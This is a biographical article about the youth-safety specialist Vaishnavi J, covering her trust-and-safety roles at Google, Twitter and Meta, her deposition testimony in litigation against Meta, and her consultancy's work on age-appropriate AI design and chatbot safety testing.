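# Vaishnavi J: from youth safety policy at Google, Twitter and Meta to Vyanams Strategies

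## Her early career: child safety at Google and safety policy at Twitter

Vaishnavi J is a specialist in children's online safety and the founder of Vyanams Strategies (Vys), which advises companies, governments and civil society groups on digital products for children and teenagers. She previously worked for about eleven years at Google, Twitter and Meta, where her last role was global head of youth policy. She also co-chairs the board of the Integrity Institute and advises the Sustainable Media Center, according to All Tech Is Human's biography *Vaishnavi J*. Most of the public record of her career consists of interviews and biographies like this one, so it relies on her own account. The main outside support for the years before Meta are a post that Google published under her name in 2014 and the recollections of a former Twitter colleague.

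### The work of trust and safety

Her profession is trust and safety, in which an online company's staff write, enforce and revise the rules that protect its users. *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* (Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, 2023) traces the field to the network administrators and volunteers who dealt with harassment in the internet's early days. From about 2004, as social media grew, companies began to write and enforce their rules centrally, increasingly with automation. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field includes people who tackle fraud or process requests from the police, as well as those who remove bad posts.

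A content policy is a company's written rules on what users, or its own chatbot, may say or show. Vaishnavi J, interviewed in *Through to Thriving* by her former Twitter colleague Navaroli (2025), compared such a policy to "the rules of the road" and added that it is only one part of what is needed. The rest is enforcement: detection, automated decisions, human review and penalties. For example, a company that forbids harassment still has to decide whether software should look for harassing posts or staff should wait for a complaint, which cases a person reads, and what happens to the author.

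TSPA's curriculum describes how companies choose between searching for violations and waiting for reports. They tend to search when the material is public, the harm is severe and the definition leaves few grey areas. They tend to wait when messages are private or the violation is mild. Child sexual abuse material is an exception, and a company may look for it even in one-to-one chats despite the privacy concern. Money also matters, since a small service often lacks the engineers to build detection software. Two companies with identical content policies can therefore treat the same post differently.

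Many companies record each smaller offence as a strike and suspend the account when it reaches a set number of strikes, called the strike threshold. Suspensions often get longer with each repeat offence before a permanent ban, partly to change the user's behaviour and partly to show that the offences add up. A single grave violation can be enough for a ban.

Navaroli remembers a time at Twitter when staff could only keep a post up or take it down. Later they had more tools. The range of remediations, meaning the responses between leaving something alone and removing or banning it, is now long. TSPA reproduces a list of several dozen by the law professor Eric Goldman. A company can cover a post with a warning, restrict it to adults, switch off the comments, drop it from search results or stop its author earning money from it. It can also block one feature, such as live streaming, and leave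 the rest of the account working. X, Twitter's successor, has adopted many of these. Its *Our range of enforcement options* describes, among other measures, a temporary read-only mode in which a user can read but not post. Vaishnavi J has made this middle ground something of a theme. She called the choice between allowing and banning "a false binary" in All Tech Is Human's *Trust and Safety Leader Interview* in early 2024.

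In her field, youth policy is the set of rules and product requirements that a company applies to users under 18. Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age; the British regulator Ofcom uses the term to cover both. Age-appropriate design means building a product whose features and content suit its young users' stage of development.

### Disney and Google

Vaishnavi J has a bachelor's degree from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in information technology and intellectual property law from the University of Hong Kong. She lists her Berkeley subject as international political economy in Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers*. Her biographies do not give dates for either degree.

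Her first job after college was at Disney Imagineering, the studio that helps design Disney's parks and resorts. Disney had to think about children's emotional as well as physical safety, and she told Navaroli the job taught her that a company could build places that were safe and magical for children and still be innovative and very successful. She drew this lesson long afterwards and now sells advice on the same principle, and the Disney job does not appear in her published work history. Still, the lesson explains why she treats safety more as a design problem than as a matter of policing.

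At Google she worked in public policy, dealing with governments and outside groups rather than writing the rules that moderators apply. On her profile at Graphite, a marketplace for independent consultants, she gives her Google title as public policy analyst and her territory as Asia-Pacific, the Middle East, Africa and Russia. She built campaigns and networks of experts around regulations on child safety, privacy and security, advised Google's policy teams in individual countries, and represented the company at bodies such as UNESCO and the Internet Governance Forum.

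The best evidence for her years at Google is a Safer Internet Day post on the company's Asia-Pacific blog. In it, Vaishnavi J (2014) described a campaign of safety workshops across India with two local organisations, a roundtable with safety advocates in Australia, and support for a government information security campaign in Japan. She signed the post as "Public Policy & Government Relations Associate". Later biographies give her a more senior-sounding role. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Vaishnavi J*, for example, describes her as Google's child safety policy lead for Asia-Pacific. The two descriptions are compatible if "lead" refers to her subject and "associate" to her rank. She may also have been promoted after 2014.

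The post also advised families to talk about the dos and don'ts of the internet, and parents to turn on SafeSearch, YouTube's Safety Mode or the filters in the Google Play store. Adults had to find these protections and turn them on themselves. Ten years later, in the All Tech Is Human interview, she criticised earlier approaches, of which her 2014 post is a fair example, for outsourcing the work to parents and educators instead of looking at the companies that build the products.

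### Twitter

Vaishnavi J joined Twitter in 2016, according to the dates on her profile. She started in the Singapore office, and both All Tech Is Human and FOSI describe her as the company's first head of safety for Asia-Pacific. Twitter certainly had a regional post of this kind. The NUS Centre for International Law (2023) lists one in the biography of another former Twitter employee, whose job was to launch policies and enforcement worldwide, allow for local nuances and manage high-profile escalations (difficult cases passed up by reviewers). The claim that Vaishnavi J was the first to lead safety in the region comes from her biographies. An undated job notice, Twitter's *Crisis Response Specialist, Site Policy, T&S, Singapore*, describes policy staff in the office as concentrating on safety and cybercrime, and as representing their team to the region's legal, public policy and communications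 departments.

She then moved to San Francisco for what she described to Navaroli as a more global portfolio. On Graphite, she reports managing a safety policy and content moderation team for live video, with staff in Singapore, Dublin and San Francisco. She also reports developing policies on bullying and harassment, suicide and self-injury, the glorification of violence, dehumanisation, and public-interest exceptions.

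Live video is hard to moderate because a broadcast may end before anyone reads a complaint about it. Twitter's live-streaming app, Periscope, first asked viewers to help moderate comments. *Twitter moves to curb nastiness at Periscope* (2016) reported that when a viewer flagged a comment, the app would poll a small random group of other viewers. If they judged the comment abusive or spam, its author could not comment for a while in that broadcast. In *Safer conversation for live video*, Twitter announced that it would keep the votes but, from 10 August 2018, would also review and suspend accounts that repeatedly sent abusive chats. Gallucci (2018) covered the change for *Fortune* in *Twitter Will Suspend Accounts That Repeatedly Troll Live Broadcasts*. Unlike the earlier penalty, a suspension applied across broadcasts. Twitter did not publish how many abusive chats counted as "repeatedly".

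Twitter developed its rule on dehumanising language more publicly. On 25 September 2018, two senior staff, Gadde and Harvey (2018), asked users to comment on a draft before it entered the rules, in *Twitter expand hate speech policy to include dehumanizing language*. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 responded with *Proposed dehumanisation policy fails to address concerns*. It asked Twitter for case studies, or at least more detail on how it applied its policies, and for a clear line between threats, harassment and merely offensive content. Its complaint was largely that the draft did not show how reviewers would apply the rule.

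Both changes fall within the years and subjects that Vaishnavi J describes, but neither announcement names her, and no Twitter announcement from 2016 to 2020 is known to do so. This is only weak evidence against her account. Badiei and colleagues explain that companies long kept their internal rules and enforcement confidential, partly to avoid instructing bad actors and partly to protect staff, many of whom wrote to users under pseudonyms because people had threatened or stalked them. Navaroli confirms that she and Vaishnavi J worked together at Twitter, but how much Vaishnavi J contributed to any one policy remains unconfirmed.

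Some of the policies on her list make sense only with a wide range of remediations. A person who posts about self-injury may need help more than a penalty, and TSPA gives the example of a message with helpline details that only the person who posted can see. Under a public-interest exception, the company leaves up a post that breaks the rules because it judges that the public should be able to see it, but puts the post behind a notice and limits its reach.

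A team needs a way to compare harms if it is to make such choices consistently. Vaishnavi J reports that she built "harm frameworks" at Twitter that product and policy teams could use to rate a harm's severity and frequency, and then consider suitable responses. None of these frameworks seems to be public, but TSPA's curriculum and her later interviews make the reasoning behind them fairly clear.

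The more severe the abuse, the further a company will go over a single case. Child sexual abuse material is rare compared with other kinds of abuse, but one instance is enough to justify removal, a ban and a report to the authorities, and the company will search for it without waiting for a complaint. Frequency matters more for insults in a live chat. One insult does limited damage, but a steady stream can spoil a broadcast, and no company has enough staff to read each one carefully. Sensible responses are quick and need little staff time, such as a vote by viewers, a temporary loss of the right to comment, and suspension for repeat offenders. TSPA also advises companies to consider who the offender is and how they are likely to react, since a user who broke a rule by accident may need only an explanation.

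In the 2024 interview, Vaishnavi J described her method as finding where a company can reduce a harm, setting out the possible measures, and working out how to tell whether they succeed. At Twitter, the aim was to reduce the prevalence of harm. If Twitter suspended repeat offenders but viewers still saw as many abusive chats as before, the measure would have failed, however many accounts Twitter had suspended.

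The severity score is the weak point because somebody has to assign it. Vaishnavi J later gave an example of how this goes wrong in a conversation with Nevala on the podcast *Pondering AI*. Her firm, working with researchers, found that young people with long experience of online games often did not regard violent threats as threats, whether they sent or received them. Adults find such language shocking and punish it most heavily. Yet young people felt more hurt by a photograph of four friends in which someone had tagged only three, and content policies did not cover that. She did not propose dropping the penalties for threats, but argued that adults who rate harms by their own reactions will miss some of what hurts children.

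### The dates

The table follows the dates on her Graphite profile, with the Disney job and the separate Instagram post added from the Navaroli interview.

| Years | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Before Google, dates unknown | Disney Imagineering | First job after college |
| 2012–2016 | Google | Child safety, privacy and security policy |
| 2016–2020 | Twitter | Safety policy for Asia-Pacific, then live video and global safety policy |
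| 2020–2023 | Meta | Safety and wellbeing at Instagram, then youth policy across Meta's apps |
| From September 2023 | Vys | Founder and principal |

The profile lists every job before Vys as starting and ending in January, which suggests that she entered only years and the site supplied the months. Any of these dates could therefore be off by most of a year. The start of her career is even less certain. While still at Meta, which she left in 2023, she claimed more than 13 years in the field on Eventible, and in September 2025 she told Navaroli that it was "around 14, 15 years". Both figures suggest that she started in about 2010, two years before the profile has her at Google. Either she joined Google earlier than the profile shows or she is counting other work. The founding date of Vys is also slightly uncertain. She told Navaroli in 2025 that she had started it "last year", but All Tech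 Is Human was already introducing her as its founder in early 2024, which favours the profile's date.

Only one biography contradicts the sequence outright. Leimena's *Vaishnavi J*, written for a conference in 2025, puts her at Twitter from 2020 to 2023 and at Meta from 2022 to 2023. These periods overlap, and the biography lists nothing for 2016 to 2020 and omits Instagram. She told Navaroli that she left Twitter for Instagram and that her role then grew to cover all of Meta's apps. That account fits the profile and is incompatible with a Twitter job lasting until 2023. The most likely explanation is a mistake, since the profile gives the dates 2020 to 2023 for Meta. Leimena's dates for Meta may be right if she moved from Instagram's safety post to company-wide youth policy in 2022.

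## Safety and youth policy at Instagram and Meta

In 2020 Vaishnavi J left Twitter to become head of safety and wellbeing at Instagram, a role that later expanded to head of youth policy across Meta's apps. In her Eventible speaker profile from that later period, she describes the role as covering Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, WhatsApp and Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division.

*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes repeatedly from the sworn deposition of Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023. Lawyers for six school districts filed the brief in the federal litigation in Northern California over whether Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google have harmed young people's mental health. No known published page uses both forms of her name, but the first name, initial, post and joining year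 all match those of Vaishnavi J, so the identification is hard to doubt.

In the brief, the plaintiffs describe her as new to the job in about March 2020, and a lawyer's question at the deposition put her time at Meta at three and a half years. If both are right, she left in the second half of 2023, shortly before she founded Vys, rather than in January, the date on her profile.

The lawyers were arguing that Meta had neglected children, and they chose which parts of her deposition to quote, often less than a sentence at a time. The rest of the deposition may well qualify some of what follows.

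### Advice and decisions

Vaishnavi J wrote on Graphite that she "developed and launched" policies at Twitter. She described her work at Meta more modestly, saying her team advised, gave expert input, assessed risks and worked with product teams on mitigations. The change in wording is probably accurate, because a youth policy team can draft a rule, rate a risk and recommend a product change, but engineers who answer to someone else have to build it, another department supplies the people who read users' reports, and executives decide what to launch.

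One example of this arrangement is a dispute from her first year, which the plaintiffs reconstruct from internal documents. Instagram was considering making teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily reach them. Meta estimated that this would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. In August 2020 the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the change at once. The growth team recommended against it because it expected Instagram to lose 2.2% of its daily teenage users over five years as a result. Meta did not launch the change that year.

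In 2021 Meta introduced a narrower version, for new users under 16. Instagram showed them a screen that asked them to choose between public and private, with private already selected. Vaishnavi J testified that even this was not a true default, which would keep the account private until its owner went into the settings and changed it. She said the distinction was important because most users leave their default settings alone until a moment of crisis. Meta did not extend private settings to all teenagers until the end of 2024.

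Executives also decided some content policy questions. In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and consulted 18 outside experts, a large majority of whom recommended a permanent ban. In May 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided that users could make and share such filters, but that Instagram would not promote them in its gallery. Staff had listed competitiveness and growth among the key considerations.

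She testified that it was "generally pretty difficult to make safety changes that might impact ...". This is narrower than the plaintiffs' claim that Meta simply refused to invest in children's safety. It does not rule out changes that had little effect on growth, and Meta made a number of changes in her areas while she was there.

### The youth policy portfolio

On Graphite, Vaishnavi J says she led the team that advised on age verification, age-appropriate content and features, age-based recommendations and parental supervision. No known source credits her with a particular Meta feature. When she praised Instagram's "restrict" tool to Navaroli, she credited the platform and the teenagers it had consulted. The tool lets users keep a bully at a distance without openly ending the relationship, as those teenagers had wanted.

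Most of Instagram's other protections for teenagers depend on knowing their age. Instagram only began asking new users for a date of birth in December 2019, and required it from existing users in 2021. A typed birthday is weak evidence of age. According to internal figures in the plaintiffs' brief, at least 30% to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults, so any setting reserved for teenagers would have missed them.

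In March 2021 Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them, but the same weakness undermined this restriction. In February 2022 staff found that half of the message requests reaching teenagers still came from adults, partly because the block did not cover users whose age Meta could not predict and let through senders who had stated no age. Meta sometimes predicted users' ages to decide which advertisements to show them. Vaishnavi J testified that if the company could do this for business purposes, it "should also be able to do that for integrity purposes", integrity being the company's term for work against abuse.

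Meta's rules bar children under 13. Vaishnavi J called the process for reporting their accounts "very clunky" and said it produced far fewer reports than it might have. Even so, Meta had a backlog of between 450,000 and 2.7 million suspected underage accounts between 2020 and 2021, and she testified that nobody had the job of clearing it.

The posts and accounts that Instagram recommended could put teenagers in contact with people they had never sought out. An internal audit in 2022 found that Instagram had suggested 1.4 million potentially abusive accounts to teenage users in a single day. To filter harmful posts, Meta relied partly on classifiers, programs that detect prohibited material automatically, but she testified that they were "very ineffective on short-form video". Her colleagues could not fix this before Instagram launched Reels, its short-video feature, in August 2020.

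In 2019 Instagram announced a test that hid the number of likes on posts, because its researchers had found that visible counts made users compare themselves unfavourably with others. Meta released the feature in 2021 as an optional setting, and 0.72% of users turned it on. Vaishnavi J said the released version "did not address the core issue of negative social comparison".

Meta introduced parental supervision on Instagram in 2022 and on Facebook in 2023. She explained that in Instagram's first version, parent and teenager both had to agree to supervision, and either could end it. This has some merit, since some teenagers have good reason to fear a controlling parent. But it made supervision easy to avoid, and only 0.38% of young Instagram users enrolled from November 2023 to March 2025. She described Teen Accounts, launched in 2024, as an "about-turn". Users under 16 with these accounts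 need a parent's permission to loosen their settings.

Her team also advised on laws, including four that she lists. COPPA, the American children's privacy law, requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. The Age Appropriate Design Code sets British standards for services that children are likely to use, and California passed a law of the same name in 2022. The other two are the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Bill, which did not become law until October 2023. She worked with product, legal and regulatory teams to prioritize features and policy changes based on upcoming rules, other companies' practices and expert opinion.

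Regulation gave such a team an argument that did not depend on goodwill. In 2020, the teams that wanted private accounts cited regulators' expectations as well as those of parents and teenagers. After Arkansas passed a law requiring age verification, Meta built a tool to comply, then paused it when the law changed. COPPA had less effect. Meta admitted in the litigation that it had not sought verifiable parental consent for children under 13 on Instagram since 2012, arguing that it does not allow them there.

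Her work on newer products is the least documented. She says she assessed the policy risks of generative AI and virtual reality features and worked with product teams to reduce them. She also oversaw what she calls the first roundtables to bring together experts on youth, virtual reality and AI, whose advice contributed to updates to the virtual reality products. Neither the assessments nor the advice seems to be public, so it is unclear what Meta changed as a result.

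### Missing tools for reporting child abuse

In March 2020, Instagram users could report spam, intellectual property violations or the promotion of firearms, but according to the plaintiffs' brief, they had no specific option for reporting child sexual abuse material. Vaishnavi J testified that she found this "very surprising" because most platforms had one. She raised the issue several times, and colleagues told her that the option would take too much work to build and that Meta would then have to review the resulting reports.

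She rejected the first reason, since Instagram needed only to add a line to an existing list. The second had more substance, because the plaintiffs accept that reviewing the reports would have been significant extra work, though they argue that Meta should have done it. They also write that Meta "went out of its way to stymie" reports. In the passages they quote, she said that Meta refused to spend staff time, which is a serious failing but does not establish that it wanted to keep reports away. She agreed that the approach failed to put children's safety first.

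Her side also wanted to tell Instagram users that they could report disappearing messages if they did so in time, but Meta declined because its reviewers lacked the resources to handle more reports. An internal Meta document from July 2020, disclosed in a lawsuit by New Mexico, gives some independent support for this account. In it, staff listed the difficulty of reporting disappearing videos among "immediate product vulnerabilities" that could harm children (Fortune, 2024).

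### The 17-strike threshold

Vaishnavi J became known outside her profession through testimony that takes up a few lines of the brief, which became public on 21 November 2025. According to KOAA, *Time* magazine reported it first. She testified that under Meta's policy "you could incur 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation", and the 17th would bring a suspension. She called this "a very, very high strike threshold" by any measure across the industry.

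The plaintiffs use stronger terms, describing the rule as one for accounts engaged in the "trafficking of humans for sex" and concluding that Meta does not delete accounts that have engaged in sex trafficking more than fifteen times. Their lawyers cite both her deposition and an internal document for the quoted phrase, so it may not be hers.

Prostitution and solicitation can involve consenting adults, whereas trafficking involves force, fraud, coercion or a child. An adult who advertised her own services 16 times could have collected the same strikes as a trafficker. This is only a partial defence of Meta, because reviewers often cannot tell from an advertisement whether the person in it is acting freely, so a lenient threshold for the whole category also protects traffickers.

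Meta may also have removed each of the 16 offending items while leaving the account open. It is unclear from the quoted lines whether it did, whether old strikes expired, or whether one grave violation could close an account sooner. But Meta can count only the violations it finds, so an account with 16 strikes may have broken the rule far more often.

Several news reports were imprecise about the details. The Daily Beast's *Lawsuit Alleges Meta ‘Lied To Congress’ About Harms To Kids* described suspension as deletion. The Blaze's *Meta had 17-STRIKE policy for sex traffickers, ex-employee says* reports that Vaishnavi J was shocked to learn of the 17-strike threshold, raised it in 2020 and was told it was too difficult to address. IBTimes UK's *Meta 'Lied to Congress' About Risks on Kids, Refused to Enforce Protections* also says she learned of the threshold when she joined. In the brief, she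 was surprised that there was no option for reporting child abuse, and when she raised that problem she was told it was too difficult to address. The lawyers do not say when she learned of the threshold, though the internal document they cite alongside it appears to be from 2020.

In a statement to *Time*, which The Blaze reproduced, a Meta spokesperson responded to the allegations as a whole, saying that they "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that for over a decade the company had listened to parents and made real changes to protect teenagers, such as Teen Accounts. The complaint about selective quotation is fair as a description of the brief's form, but Meta did not dispute the number 17 or give its current threshold in that statement.

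### The trials of 2026

The plaintiffs had filed the brief to persuade Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers that the evidence justified a trial. On 9 February 2026 she ruled against the companies in the case of Breathitt County, Kentucky, one of the six districts, in an *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge does not decide at this stage whether witnesses are right, so her ruling does not mean she accepted the testimony.

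No known published account shows that a jury heard Vaishnavi J's deposition in 2026, or that she appeared in person. But jurors did hear about the threshold in New Mexico's case against Meta, which Courtroom View Network (2026) dates from 9 February to 25 March. The computer scientist Brian Levine, an expert witness, took them through internal documents, one of which set out a 17-strike threshold for prostitution and sexual solicitation. The legal news service MLex reported that Levine told jurors he did not know where Meta had got the number, but that it was "awfully high for sex trafficking". Like the school districts, he moved from prostitution and sexual solicitation to sex trafficking. Still, an internal document records the figure, so it no longer depends on Vaishnavi J's memory.

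The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to TNW's *Tennessee tells jury Meta knew Instagram harmed teens and stayed silent*. The jury had also heard much other evidence about child exploitation, and nothing links the award to the 17-strike threshold. At a later hearing on remedies, where the state asked for $3.7 billion and a redesign of Meta's platforms, Levine recommended suspending users after one strike for child sexual exploitation, MLex reported. The 17-strike threshold applied to a broader offence.

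A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Strike rules hardly mattered in that case. Vaishnavi J's testimony about growth bears more closely on the trial that opened in Oakland in August 2026. Bansal (2026) explained in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that four states accuse Meta of breaking consumer protection law, and that the jury only advises Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who decides the case. The Irish Times (2026) reported that a lawyer for the states promised testimony from half a dozen former employees besides the whistleblower Arturo Béjar, but did not name them.

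People whose evidence is public describe much the same company as she did. Béjar testified that Meta's culture made it "practically impossible" to deliver features for wellbeing and safety, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). George Volichenko, a data scientist who returned to Meta in 2022 and 2023, worked on Instagram's mental well-being team. Ortutay's *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (2026) reports his account of a proposal to turn on break reminders by default for younger teenagers. The team did not get approval because the change was likely to lower Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected in court to judging the company by one feature when it had launched many and tried to improve them over time.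 Meta has since turned the reminders on by default for teenagers.

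## Vyanams Strategies: what the firm does and how it works

Vaishnavi J founded Vyanams Strategies (Vys) after leaving Meta in 2023. Her Graphite profile gives September as the start date, but she gave Navaroli a later one. In Pondering AI's *Safety by Design with Vaishnavi J*, an interview from late 2024, she described the firm as about 11 months old. Vys' *What will influence companies' child safety roadmaps in 2025?* (2025), published that January, described the firm as entering its second year of operation. She probably set up Vys in September 2023 and began working with clients around the turn of the year, which would explain the two dates.

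Vaishnavi J told Pondering AI that she started the firm partly because most companies, unlike Google, Twitter and Meta, cannot afford specialists to work out what a new law requires of a product. Regulations were changing so quickly that she sometimes heard panic in the voices of people who came to her. Product managers would ask her simply to tell them what to build. She told Navaroli that she also wanted small and medium-sized companies with products for children to benefit from what she had learned at large ones.

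### Clients and services

Most of the projects Vaishnavi J has described were for companies, though Vys also works for civil society groups and governments. Her FOSI biography lists product guidance, content policies, workflows for operations staff, trust and safety strategies and organisational design. On Graphite, she mentions building a network of independent experts for a client, analysing the risks of upcoming regulations that affect young people, and writing global community standards with a process for escalating difficult cases.

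She describes her staff as "fractional product managers and policy experts", meaning that a client buys part of a specialist's time instead of hiring one. For example, a small game studio with no safety staff might want to add voice chat. Someone would have to decide which age groups can use it, write the rules, make sure complaints reach a person and tell the engineers what the law requires. Vys would do this work until the launch, and the studio would hire its own people once it had the money.

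This arrangement works better for a launch than for the years after it. Vaishnavi J told Navaroli that recognising new kinds of abuse takes people, and a studio that has not yet hired anyone has nobody to do that once its adviser leaves.

No client of Vys is publicly known by name. The firm comes closest to identifying its clients' work in *White House Unveils National AI Strategy, EU Deadlock Halts CSAM Detection Framework* (2026), where it reports helping some of them prepare for Brazil's Digital ECA, an online safety law that took effect on 17 March 2026. Among other things, the law requires companies to link the accounts of users under 16 to parental supervision tools and bans them from offering minors loot boxes (randomised rewards in games). Reddit temporarily suspended its Brazilian users under 16 while it built the parental tools, and Rockstar Games stopped selling its titles through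 its own store in Brazil. Neither company is known to be a client, but clients presumably pay Vys to help them avoid this kind of disruption.

Nobody appears to have published or independently assessed the results of the firm's advice. Consultants usually keep their clients' business confidential, so this is no sign of failure, but it leaves Vaishnavi J's own descriptions as the only evidence. In one, a product manager came to her assuming he would have to keep children off a product he was planning. She examined it and told him children could use it if he made "two or three tweaks". She did not name the product or specify the changes.

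### Safety by design in product planning

Safety by design means building protections into each stage of product development, not adding them after harm appears. For Vys, the first stage is roadmapping, when a company decides what to build over the next quarter or year. Vaishnavi J told Pondering AI that companies sometimes leave safety until later. By then, engineers may have built the feature and would have to redo their work to change it.

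She therefore wants planners to first set out what regulators, users, civil society and advertisers expect, and then consider how these expectations affect each thing they hope to build. Vys spent much of autumn 2024 helping companies do this for their 2025 plans. Some departments at companies already operating in Europe had little to change because European regulations imposed similar duties, but product planning needed more attention. In January 2025 Vys also advised companies to write down their safety criteria, set measurable goals and have people from several disciplines assess the risks.

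By her own testimony, it was hard at Meta to make safety changes that might reduce growth. She now tells clients that safety helps growth. She argues that people who feel safe stay with a service for longer, even if each visit is shorter, and that adults often do not want to share a chat room with ten-year-olds. This is plausible, but she concedes that the long-term benefit is "really difficult to quantify", which puts safety teams at a serious disadvantage inside a company. Meta's growth team, by contrast, could estimate how many teenage users it would lose by making their accounts private.

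### The age-appropriate AI framework

The firm's best-documented product is a framework for designing generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, for children. Vys developed it for a client and released an abridged version in the May 2024 issue of its newsletter, Quire, as *Building a Framework for Designing Age-Appropriate AI*.

Vys began by listing the tasks that large AI models can perform for children, with specific examples. It then considered which of children's rights most need protection at different ages and stages of development. Finally, it grouped these rights, and the mitigations that protect them, under four headings:

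- privacy and expression
- fairness and equity
- safety and wellbeing
- transparency and accountability

A company using this method might start with a chatbot that helps children write stories. A seven-year-old may type in her full name and school, so the company could design the chatbot to discard such details. A fifteen-year-old may want to write about a friend who self-harms. If the chatbot refuses, it restricts her expression and may end a conversation that could have shown her where to find help. The company could instead let her continue, with the chatbot leaving out descriptions of self-harm methods and offering a helpline. Both children are writing stories, but their ages change which right is most at risk and how the company should respond.

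The framework draws on four main documents: General comment No. 25 from the United Nations committee on children's rights, which explains how those rights apply online; Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code; the European Union's AI Act; and UNICEF's draft guidance on AI policy for children. The framework fits Vaishnavi J's description of her firm as a translator that turns existing research and regulation into instructions for product teams.

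One measure she has taken from it is to remind children repeatedly that a chatbot is not human. She told Pondering AI that most chatbots rarely did so, although research on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa had already shown that children become attached to technology. That finding is a good reason to worry about attachment, but it is not evidence that reminders weaken it. In March 2026, Vys reported that Pennsylvania's Senate had approved a bill requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

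She admitted that the four categories overlap. For example, transparency can help to secure fairness, and fairness can protect a child's freedom of expression. The overlap does little harm if a company uses the categories as a checklist, since it will only consider some measures twice. She also expected the framework to change significantly and invited comments.

Conflicts between rights are harder. A company that keeps no record of a child's conversations protects her privacy, but it may miss signs of danger that emerge over several days. The headings alone don't determine which right should prevail. Vaishnavi J acknowledged this problem to Navaroli and advised bringing such conflicts to young advisers and the trust and safety team well before launch.

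The full framework has narrower age ranges, covers specific aspects of AI models and includes a model of the product development process. A product team would probably need these details most, but only the client and the firm are known to have them. Outsiders can therefore judge the principles but not much of the practical advice. J told Navaroli she thought Vys was one of the first companies to publish a framework of this kind, which may be true, although UNICEF had drafted its guidance earlier. Vys was still recommending the framework to product teams in March 2026.

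### Consulting young people

Some companies have youth councils, groups of young people who advise them on their products. Vaishnavi J thinks many of these councils have little influence because companies consult them too late. As she described it to Navaroli, a product team typically plans its next six months, ranks the features by priority and starts work. More than halfway through, it remembers to ask the council for its opinion, then thanks the members and sends them home with some branded gifts.

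She recommends holding the council's sessions before planning begins, so that its views can influence what the company builds. The team should then schedule review points, which she calls "circuit breakers". For example, it might reserve the second week of February to test early ideas with the council, while the team can still change or drop them. Setting the date in advance also makes it harder for a busy team to skip the consultation.

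Vys has helped clients write a framework for checking products against young people's digital rights, including safety, privacy and access to information. Vaishnavi J wants every product manager and engineer to do this check as part of their job, and companies to keep the council informed of their decisions. She says Vys has recommended circuit breakers to clients, but it is not known whether any client has changed a product as a result.

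Young people may describe a problem well without knowing what a company could build to solve it. Vaishnavi J's example is Instagram's Restrict tool. Instagram's *Introducing the “Restrict” Feature to Protect Against Bullying* (2019) explains that young people were reluctant to block or report peers who bullied them. Restrict let them protect themselves quietly and still keep an eye on the bully. A team that heard teenagers ask for better protection from bullying might instead have built a stronger block button.

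Vaishnavi J joined Instagram in 2020, so she had no part in this as an employee. The head of Instagram, Mosseri (2019), announced new measures against bullying in *Our Commitment to Lead the Fight Against Online Bullying* in July 2019, and the company released Restrict to all users that October.

Restrict is still a good example. According to Michigan Public (2019), Instagram tested it on a small percentage of English-speaking users and found that it significantly reduced bullying and unwanted interactions. Most people used it on someone they also knew offline, which supports the teenagers' explanation, because it is awkward to block a classmate you will see the next morning. These findings are Instagram's account of its own product, though.

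Consulting young people has limits, even when a company does it early. Nevala, the host of Pondering AI, pointed out that children may lack a wider perspective and that companies may need to weigh their views differently. Vaishnavi J agreed that everyone is biased, but said adults notice children's biases faster than their own. This is a fair reason to listen to children, but a company still has to decide what to do when a council asks for something risky.

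A council is also too small to speak for all young users. She told Navaroli that if she were in charge of US regulation, she would start by bringing together representative samples of young people from across the country. Small companies could hardly afford that. Vys relies largely on academics and civil society groups for evidence about children, and she says her staff are "not researchers". But they do hear from some young people directly. In summer 2025 the firm took on its first high-school interns and graduate fellows, and she joined a Stanford programme in which high-school students suggested ways to handle online harms.

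### Chatbot policies and red teaming

Vys has written several content policies for chatbots and guidelines for enforcing them at scale. A company may forbid its chatbot to use sexual language with a young child, for example, but the chatbot still needs a way to respond when a child brings up sex. It could decline to answer, change the subject, suggest talking to an adult or offer guidance.

Penalties designed for social media are of little use here. A company can remove a user's abusive post and record a strike against the account, but if its own chatbot produces the same words, the company has to correct the chatbot.

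After Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, Vaishnavi J discussed them with Navaroli. She said readers could not fully judge the rules without knowing how Meta enforced them. Her own firm's work is similarly hard to judge because none of the chatbot policies or enforcement guidelines it has written for clients seems to be public.

Red teaming means probing a system for failures. A tester might pose as a thirteen-year-old, ask a chatbot about dieting over several days and record when its answers become dangerous. Vys does this for platforms, including what she calls "secondary AI applications", apparently products built on another company's model. The developer of such a product may know little about how the underlying model responds to children.

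Vaishnavi J also sees red teaming as a way around companies' reluctance to share data. She told Navaroli that the law prevents companies from releasing some of it, and that regulators and civil society groups should collect their own through testing and surveys. Other organisations have shown that this can work. In *Congress Continues Debates Over the KIDS Act and KOSA*, a summer 2026 issue of Quire, Farrell summarised a study in which researchers from New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found a failure rate of at least 50%. In another study, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation investigated risks in Latin America using childlike personas, which encountered sexualised, violent or emotionally harmful content almost immediately on platforms including TikTok, Instagram and X.

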